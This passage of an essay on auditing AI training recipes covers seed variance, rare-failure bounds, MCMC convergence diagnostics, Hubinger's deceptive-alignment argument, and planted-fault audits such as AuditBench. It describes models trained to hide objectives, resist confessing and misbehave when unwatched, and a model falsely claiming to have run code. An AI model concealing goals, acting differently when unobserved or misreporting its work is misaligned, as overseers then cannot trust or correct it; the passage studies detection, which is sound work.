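The wide intervals make this figure uncertain. Ten seeds would be worth 1.2 independent runs if the base model's share were 59% and the seed's 11%, and 2.7 if the shares were 16% and 37%. Both values are far below ten. Because each case combines opposite ends of separate intervals, 1.2 to 2.7 is a plausible range for n, not a formal 95% interval.

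Estimating a recipe's average from a single assistant gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. With three base models and one assistant from each, the error fell to 1.99 points. If the variance shares above apply, ten assistants from a single base model would reduce it only to about 2.8 points. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using one assistant from each put the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six assistants per recipe.

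Extra post-training seeds help even less in estimating which prompts a recipe's assistants tend to refuse. If all the profiles have about the same variance, the correlations imply that the base model accounts for 0.173 of that variance and the post-training seed for 0.016. Ten seeds on one base model are then equivalent to (0.173 + 0.016)/(0.173 + 0.016/10), or about 1.1, independent runs.

All these figures apply to the recipe's whole seed population. If a developer has already chosen a base model and will only repeat the post-training, the relevant population is the set of assistants built on that base model, so ten post-training seeds are ten independent runs. An audit report should therefore give the number of base models, the number of post-training runs on each, and the population that the conclusion covers.

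An auditor who can afford several pretraining runs also has to decide how many assistants to build from each. If one pretraining run costs c times as much as one post-training run, the standard formula for two-stage sampling gives the best number as

m = √(c × w/b)

With c = 100 and the shares above, m is about 8. Using eight assistants per base model instead of one would give the same accuracy at about 28% lower cost. Extra post-training seeds help when they are cheap, but they cannot replace more base models.

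### When no run fails

Effective sample size describes the accuracy of an average. A rare failure needs a different calculation. If a recipe produces a flawed network with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all free of the flaw is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit finds no flawed networks in ten independent runs, the upper limit on the recipe's flaw rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or 26%. A recipe that produced a flawed network in a quarter of its runs would pass such an audit more than 5% of the time.

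| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The "rule of three" gives an approximate limit of 3/n. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies it to reasoning written by base models before fine-tuning. None of 1,000 traces was in Greek, so the limit on the true rate is 0.3%. Because the 1,000 observations are answers rather than training runs, this limit applies to how often that model would reason in Greek on similar questions, not to models from other runs. Similarly, an auditor who asks one network 100,000 questions still has only one run from the recipe.

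Shared base models weaken the bound for the same reason. Suppose ten assistants from one base model all lack a flaw. If the flaw arises independently in each post-training run, the limit is 26%. If the base model alone determines whether the flaw appears, the auditor has observed only one independent case and the limit is 95%. The effective number of 1.5 does not belong in the formula for p, because it comes from the variance of average refusal rates, and a rare flaw may depend on the base model more or less strongly than that average does. Without evidence about this dependence, counting base models rather than assistants is the cautious choice.

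If one of ten independent runs is flawed, the 90% interval for the recipe's failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 39%. The auditor knows that the recipe can produce the flaw but has only a rough idea of how often.

### Capabilities that some seeds lack

The rare-outcome calculation treats each network as either having a flaw or not. Some capabilities divide training runs almost as sharply. In the addition experiments of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, runs split into successes and failures. The share of successful seeds rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. A developer who trained one model at each size could see either a smooth improvement or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds.

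The researchers tested larger models with a method that takes less compute than full pretraining. They took the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, and continued training it on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

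When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at 25% (the score for guessing) or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored about as well as guessing or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B already did so consistently at 10%. The split also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create it.

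Much of this split reflected whether a model had relearned an answer format, not how much it knew. Replacing a few layers is also a milder change than pretraining again, so the experiment does not measure how much full pretraining runs would differ. It does show that a few seeds can miss a split between runs. If half of a recipe's runs succeed, three independent seeds all give the same outcome 25% of the time, and if 80% succeed, this happens 52% of the time. An auditor who saw three similar scores would then underestimate the spread, and the usual standard error calculated from them would be much too small.

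### Comparing two fine-tuning methods

Even when the base model is fixed, a handful of seeds may be too few to show whether a change in fine-tuning helped. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, differing only in seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on Greek reasoning questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect the project had measured from changing the data or training method.

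The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. To detect a true difference of Δ between two methods with 90% probability, using a test at the 5% level, the number of seeds needed for each method is about

n = 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/Δ)²

Detecting a 6.3-point effect, the largest the project found from a single run of each method, would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. But three scores give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Across that interval, the number of seeds needed to detect the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400. The interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, but two scores near 76 and one near 69 could instead reflect an occasional failed run.

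Other behaviours were much more stable across the same three runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words. But the share of answers that did not follow the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%. The number of runs an audit needs therefore depends on the behaviour, and an auditor cannot work out that number from the accuracy scores alone.

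In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) ran into the same problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. They trained Qwen3-8B to reason about a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They compared a reward for correct decisions alone with one that gave extra credit when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning.

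To measure that dependence, they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler and recorded how often the decision changed. They then kept only the first half of the reasoning and recorded how often the decision changed again. The first rate minus the second shows how far the content of the retained half moves decisions back towards the original ones. Before reinforcement learning, this difference was 0.126 (0.403 − 0.277).

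| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Extra credit for dependence on reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

Each of the six values differed significantly from zero in a test across the evaluation examples. Mendi and Bent could have reported that rewarding accuracy makes the model's reasoning misleading if they had run only the second seed, or the opposite if they had run only the third. The averages for the two rewards differ by 0.056, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from the variation between seeds, is about 0.055. The data therefore give no good evidence that the extra credit helped.

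Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the test example, is the unit of inference when comparing rewards. All six models started from the same Qwen3-8B weights, so even a clear difference between the rewards would apply directly only to that starting model.

### The cost of more runs

Each of Mendi and Bent's reinforcement-learning runs took two to three hours. Pretraining takes far more computing. Chang and colleagues cite a project by Madaan and colleagues that pretrained ten seven-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their initial weights. Each run took about 15,000 processor-hours on A100 graphics processors. At that size, the 59 independent runs needed for a 5% limit would take about 885,000 processor-hours, or about a century on a single processor. The largest current models would need far more.

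An auditor may therefore be able to do 59 post-training runs but have only one base model to start them from. If all 59 assistants lack a flaw, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that post-training this base model produces the flaw in at most about 5% of runs. This is useful to a developer who will release an assistant built on the same base model, but it is much weaker evidence about an assistant built on a new base model pretrained from scratch.

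An auditor can do more pretraining runs on the same budget by using smaller models. In the refusal study, changing the pretraining run while keeping the same recipe lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These similar drops suggest that small models can give a first estimate of how much the pretraining run matters. The effect may be smaller in models hundreds of times bigger, and an auditor would have to test at least two pretraining runs at a larger size to find out.

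## When all runs agree and are still wrong

More independent runs give an auditor a better estimate of how much networks trained with the same recipe vary, but they do not help if every run gives the same wrong impression. This can also happen with MCMC chains.

### A peak that no chain finds

The witch's hat distribution, which has a wide flat brim and a narrow peak, is a standard example of false convergence. Geyer credits it to N. Polson. *A slowly mixing Markov chain with implications for Gibbs sampling* (Matthews, 1993) describes a Gibbs sampler that converges very slowly to its target posterior.

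Suppose a posterior has ten parameters, each between 0 and 1. The peak holds 90% of the probability in the region where all ten lie between 0.8 and 0.9. The brim spreads the other 10% evenly over the whole space. The Gibbs sampler redraws one parameter at a time, so it can enter the peak only if the other nine already lie between 0.8 and 0.9. For a chain on the brim, the probability of this is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

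Four chains of 100,000 updates each therefore have about a 0.04% chance of finding the peak. On the brim, each update is a fresh uniform draw, so the chains mix almost perfectly. R-hat is 1, the effective sample size is large and the trace plots are steady. The chains give an estimated mean of 0.5 for every parameter, but the true mean is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.82. An optimizer would not find the peak either, because the brim has no slope. A chain that started inside the peak would stay there and expose the error, but a random start has only a one in ten billion chance of landing inside it.

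Cowles and Carlin (1996), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Convergence Diagnostics*, reviewed 13 diagnostics and tested 10 of them on simple targets. They concluded that every method can miss the failures it was meant to find. On one target with two peaks, five chains gave an R-hat of 6.09 from one set of starting values and 1.08 from another. The second value would have passed the old threshold of 1.1.

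Cowles and Carlin say the problem arises because the analyst never knows the true distribution, so a diagnostic can only compare samples with other samples. In an early diagnostic, the "thick felt-tip pen test", analysts plotted estimates of the distribution a few steps apart and stopped when the curves differed by less than the width of the pen. A slow chain often passed too early because it hardly moved in a few steps.

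Geyer thought the only sure diagnostic was to start with a sampler known to mix quickly and build a series of samplers that gradually approaches the one of interest, checking at each step how long the runs need to be. Training has no obvious equivalent, because nobody has a version of a language-model training recipe that is certain to reach every kind of solution.

### A theorem about every possible diagnostic

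In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) ask whether any diagnostic could reliably detect convergence. They give the diagnostic a lot of help, starting with the chain's complete rule, as a circuit that turns the current state and some random bits into the next state. The diagnostic also receives the starting state, a time t, and a correct upper limit t_max on how long the chain takes to mix from any start.

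The diagnostic must output "yes" if the chain's total variation distance from its target falls below 1/4 − δ before step t, and "no" if the distance is still above 1/4 + δ at step ct, where c is at least 1. In all other cases, either output is acceptable.

Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in a class called statistical zero knowledge. A diagnostic that always answered correctly in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) would also solve all of those problems in polynomial time, which computer scientists believe to be impossible. The proof applies when

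c < (t_max/4t) × ln(2/(1 + 4δ))

If t_max is 100 times t and δ is 0.1, c can be as large as 8.9. The problem therefore stays hard even if the diagnostic only has to distinguish chains that have mixed by step t from chains that are still far from mixed at step 8.9t.

Two other versions of the problem are harder still. If the diagnostic must assess mixing from the worst possible starting point, the problem is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as checking that a logical formula has no solution. Without a limit on the mixing time, it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem in coNP and is believed to be larger.

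A small example shows why the worst start causes trouble. Each state of the chain is one way of setting the 100 true-or-false variables in a formula. At every step the chain jumps to a random setting, except that when the current setting makes the formula true, it stays there with probability 0.9999. If the formula has no solution, the chain mixes in one step from any start. If exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings is a solution, a chain that starts there needs about 14,000 steps to mix. A diagnostic that could always distinguish these cases could also determine whether any given formula has a solution.

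The theorem covers R-hat, R*, coupled chains and any future method that runs in polynomial time. But it is a worst-case result: any such diagnostic will fail on some chains, but the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens with the posteriors analysts meet in practice. An analyst who knows that a posterior has a single peak, for example, has much more reason to trust a good R-hat.

The theorem does not apply directly to most training runs, which have no long-run distribution to converge to, but testing a network raises a closely parallel problem. A network could behave normally unless its prompt contains one particular 100-bit password, and random prompts would practically never reveal this. If this behavior came from the training data, networks trained from every seed could share it.

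### Missed solutions and shared faults

Agreement between training runs can therefore mislead an auditor in two ways. The recipe may sometimes produce a different kind of network that did not turn up among the runs, as in the rare-outcome calculations of the previous section, and running more seeds can help find it. Or every run may have the same fault because the data and the optimizer favour it, in which case more seeds will not help.

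The scores of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT networks varied widely on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, so someone who had trained only a few poor networks could have found a better one by training more networks. All 100 did badly on passive sentences, and another hundred trained with different seeds would probably have done badly too.

A common source of shared faults is shortcut learning, as when a network relies on ink marks instead of the skin lesions themselves. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger describes a network trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. A colour detector and a shape detector would fit these data equally well, but Hubinger reports that gradient descent always finds the colour detector, so changing the seed does not produce a shape detector.

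The effect of a shared fault on an average is easy to calculate. Let b be the gap between a recipe's average test score and its average performance on the inputs that matter, and let v be the variance between runs. If an auditor uses the average test score of n runs to predict that performance, the mean squared error is

b² + v/n

If all runs share an error of 20 percentage points and vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 points, the typical error is 20.4 points for one run and 20.04 for the average of ten. Comparisons between runs, including R-hat, can help estimate the variance between runs (v) but not the error they share (b).

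An auditor who suspects a colour shortcut can expose it with a single network by swapping the colours of the test objects. Developers can also remove some shortcuts by changing the training data. Hubinger mentions an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game, in levels where the coin was always at the edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin, and training it with coins in other places would correct this.

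An auditor who does not know which shortcut to suspect can compare networks trained with different recipes. If networks with another architecture or dataset give different answers on some inputs, the original data may not have determined those answers. This check can also fail, since different recipes may lead to the same shortcut.

### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger uses the colour example to introduce a more serious possibility. A deceptively aligned model has a goal that its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. It behaves the same in training as a model with the intended goal, so both fit the training data equally well. The outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some well-fitting solutions over others.

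Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough for any successful model to understand exactly what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then succeed. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal.

Hubinger asks which of these models training would most easily produce if path dependence is high, meaning that the course of early training shapes the final model. A model first picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right. Training then improves both these substitutes and the model's knowledge of the world. To become internally aligned, the model would need a perfect version of the goal before it learned about the training process, which Hubinger considers unlikely. A corrigible model needs an exact way to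 identify what the developers want, and even small errors cause problems. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother.

The route to deception is shorter because training only has to turn one of the rough substitutes into a long-term goal. A model that understands its situation then has a reason to use everything it knows about the developers' wishes, so its performance improves at once. After that, training puts little pressure on the goal to change.

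When path dependence is low, the course of early training matters little, so Hubinger instead compares the simplicity of each kind of model and the computation it needs. An internally aligned model has to store a full description of the intended goal, while a deceptive one can have almost any long-term goal. Many more deceptive models are therefore possible, and the simplest of them is very simple. Deceptive models need slightly more computation, because they have to infer that behaving well serves their goal. Hubinger doubts that this disadvantage protects developers much, since a strong preference for fast solutions seems to make networks generalize worse.

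Hubinger's best guess is that training favours deception whether path dependence is high or low. If this is right and path dependence is low, every seed produces a deceptive model and every model passes the same tests. The results would look the same if every model were aligned. An auditor who initially assigned a 10% probability to the recipe producing deceptive models would still assign 10% after a hundred runs that agreed.

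High path dependence would not necessarily help. Different seeds might produce models with different goals, but Hubinger points out that a deceptive model performs equally well in training whatever its goal. The models' outputs could therefore still agree.

There are good replies to parts of this argument. A deceptive model must represent what the developers want and be able to find that information, or it could not behave as they wish. An aligned model could use the same information, so the difference in complexity may be small. Counting goals is also a weak guide to what training produces. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD usually found networks that were rare among perfect fits, so deceptive solutions could be numerous in the equal-fit population but rare in the seed population.

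Hubinger also accepts that the argument is weaker when the training objective is simple, because a model might learn such an objective perfectly before it understands that it is in training. He therefore guesses that pretraining alone, where the objective is only to predict text, will not produce deceptive models.

Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* considers a training process that teaches a model to follow directions within ethical limits, and identifies four properties key to the case for deceptive alignment, starting with goal-directed behaviour. In *a dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, a sceptic puts the probability of deceptive alignment at 0.1% to 1% and stresses the lack of empirical evidence. An advocate puts it at 40%, partly because people such as job seekers and politicians often misrepresent their motives when others are choosing between them.

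Such different estimates can come from fairly ordinary disagreements. Suppose deception needs four things to happen. If each has a 30% chance given the earlier ones, the overall probability is 0.8%, but it rises to 41% if each has an 80% chance. The experiments described here don't show which numbers are closer to the truth. But even someone who accepts Wheaton's estimate should not count agreement between seeds as evidence against deception unless the tests would give different results for deceptive and aligned models.

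Hubinger measures the strength of any bias towards deception in bits. Something like ensembling might overcome a 10-bit bias, but a 10,000-bit bias would require a very different training process. Choosing the best of n runs provides at most log₂ n bits of selection, so a thousand runs provide about 10. This assumes that the developer can recognize an aligned model among the thousand.

### Simulation-based calibration

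Statisticians can avoid part of this problem by testing a method on data for which they know the right answer. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* that one known answer is not enough. In their example, an unknown mean μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement y has a variance of 1 around μ. The true μ is 0, but y happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 0.5, so its 80% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and misses the true value. A faulty program that uses variances of 10 instead of 1 looks better on this test, because its interval runs from −1.8 to 3.9 and contains the true value.

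Simulation-based calibration repeats the test many times with different true values:

1. Draw a true value θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model, using θ̃.
3. Fit the model to that dataset and take L independent draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than θ̃. This count is the rank of θ̃, from 0 to L.

If the program is correct, θ̃ has the same distribution as the L posterior draws once the dataset is fixed, so its rank among them is equally likely to be any of the L + 1 possible values. The analyst plots the ranks from all the simulations and checks whether the histogram is flat.

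The shape of the histogram suggests what has gone wrong. If the posteriors are too narrow, too many true values fall near or beyond the extremes of the draws, and the histogram is high at both ends. For a bell-shaped posterior with half the correct standard deviation, 41% of true values would fall in the outer 10% of the reported distribution. If the posteriors are too wide, the histogram is high in the middle. If the draws are too low on average, the ranks are too high. Correlated draws also produce spikes at the ends, so Talts and colleagues process MCMC output before ranking it.

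The method can find some errors that comparisons between chains miss. Suppose the data show the size of θ but not its sign, so the posterior has equal peaks near −1 and +1. If every chain starts at +1 and stays near that peak, R-hat is 1. But in half the simulations the true value is near −1, below all the draws, so about half the ranks are zero.

Simulation-based calibration can still miss the error in the witch's hat example. Suppose the prior is uniform and the position of the peak depends on the data. Chains that never leave the brim then return uniform draws, as if they had sampled from the prior. The true values are also uniform, so their ranks among the draws are uniform too. Ranking a quantity that involves the data, such as the distance from the centre of the peak, can reveal the error. In the ten-parameter example, the true value would be inside the peak 90% of the time, while practically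 all the draws would be far from it.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) used the method with 999 simulations to check a statistical model of decision-making. It compared the ranks with a uniform distribution, using histograms and a plot with a confidence band that it credits to Modrák and colleagues. The ranks for three parameters passed. The paper warns that the joint distribution could be wrong even if the ranks for each parameter are uniform.

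Simulation-based calibration also tests only the computation. Talts and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the model is rich enough to describe the real world, or whether the posterior for a particular dataset contains the truth. The method is also hard to apply to neural network audits because it requires drawing true values from the same prior that the analysis uses, and nobody has a comparable distribution of the faults that training might produce.

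### Audits with planted faults

Researchers can still test an audit by training a known fault into a model and checking whether auditors find it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers plant faults because, with naturally occurring misalignment, they often do not know the right answer and cannot easily control other differences between models.

Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes how they trained it with a reward model whose flaws it could exploit, and trained it to conceal its objective. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. All the teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other faults.

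In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests repeatable by replacing human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described the model as having it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

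The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
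| A helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the investigator worse because it followed the false leads they produced. For example, models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

These rates are a reason to read a clean audit cautiously. Suppose an auditor gives a model a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the probability to 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, the probability is still 8%. False alarms need a separate test, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour.

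Repeating an audit may not help much either. If a method has a 50% chance of finding the fault in every model, two audits find 75% of the faults. But if it always finds the fault in half the models and never in the others, two audits still find only 50%. Real results lie between these extremes. With ordinary chat, the investigator detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. Several audits of the same model could therefore all miss the same behaviour.

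### Detecting a fault without its trigger

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a different kind of audit that does not depend on finding the right prompt. They trained a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but updated only a small random fraction p of its trainable weights. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, it should need fewer changes to show it openly. They measured this with

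R = e(p)/e(1)

where e(p) is the strength of the behaviour after training a fraction p of the weights, and e(1) is its strength after training all of them.

Researchers planted a different hidden behaviour in each of five copies of an eight-billion-parameter model. Each copy behaved badly only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers per attack, could not distinguish these copies from five controls. After limited training of 5% of the weights, all five copies showed their own hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls did. Training too few weights taught the models nothing, and training too many removed the difference between the copies and the controls.

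This approach could help with faults that all seeds share, because it does not depend on disagreement between runs. But the auditor cannot use another seed as the control, since it would have the same fault. The auditor could instead compare several behaviours in the same model, as Kane and colleagues did with their five copies. Four of the copies learned their own hidden behaviour most easily. The fifth copy's hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished, and none of the copies learned it well, including the fifth. The auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

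### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they created theirs with narrow fine-tuning, which tends to alter a small, recognizable part of a model's internal activity. Faults that emerge during ordinary training may be more spread out.

Detection also depends heavily on how researchers plant the fault. On average across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents, and 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, although the best tool found over 80% of the behaviours planted with documents. A detection rate therefore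 applies to a particular way of planting faults, and nobody knows which way best represents natural faults. The benchmark also has only one model for each combination of behaviour and training method, so it does not show how much detection varies between seeds.

Kane and colleagues provide some evidence from natural faults. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Their test prompts did not elicit this, but an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did. When they trained 5% of the adapter weights (a small set of weights added for fine-tuning), R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors the search had not found.

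Safety training might explain part of this difference, if it makes outbursts and drug recommendations harder to teach. But a second model, Gemma 3, has a known tendency to express distress, and it also needed fewer weights to learn this behaviour than to learn harmless habits such as answering in Greek. Together, the two cases are fairly good evidence that the method can detect some natural behaviours. They may not be typical, because the researchers could only choose behaviours that other people had already found. Such a test cannot include faults that every existing method misses, and an auditor has no direct way to measure how many of these there are.
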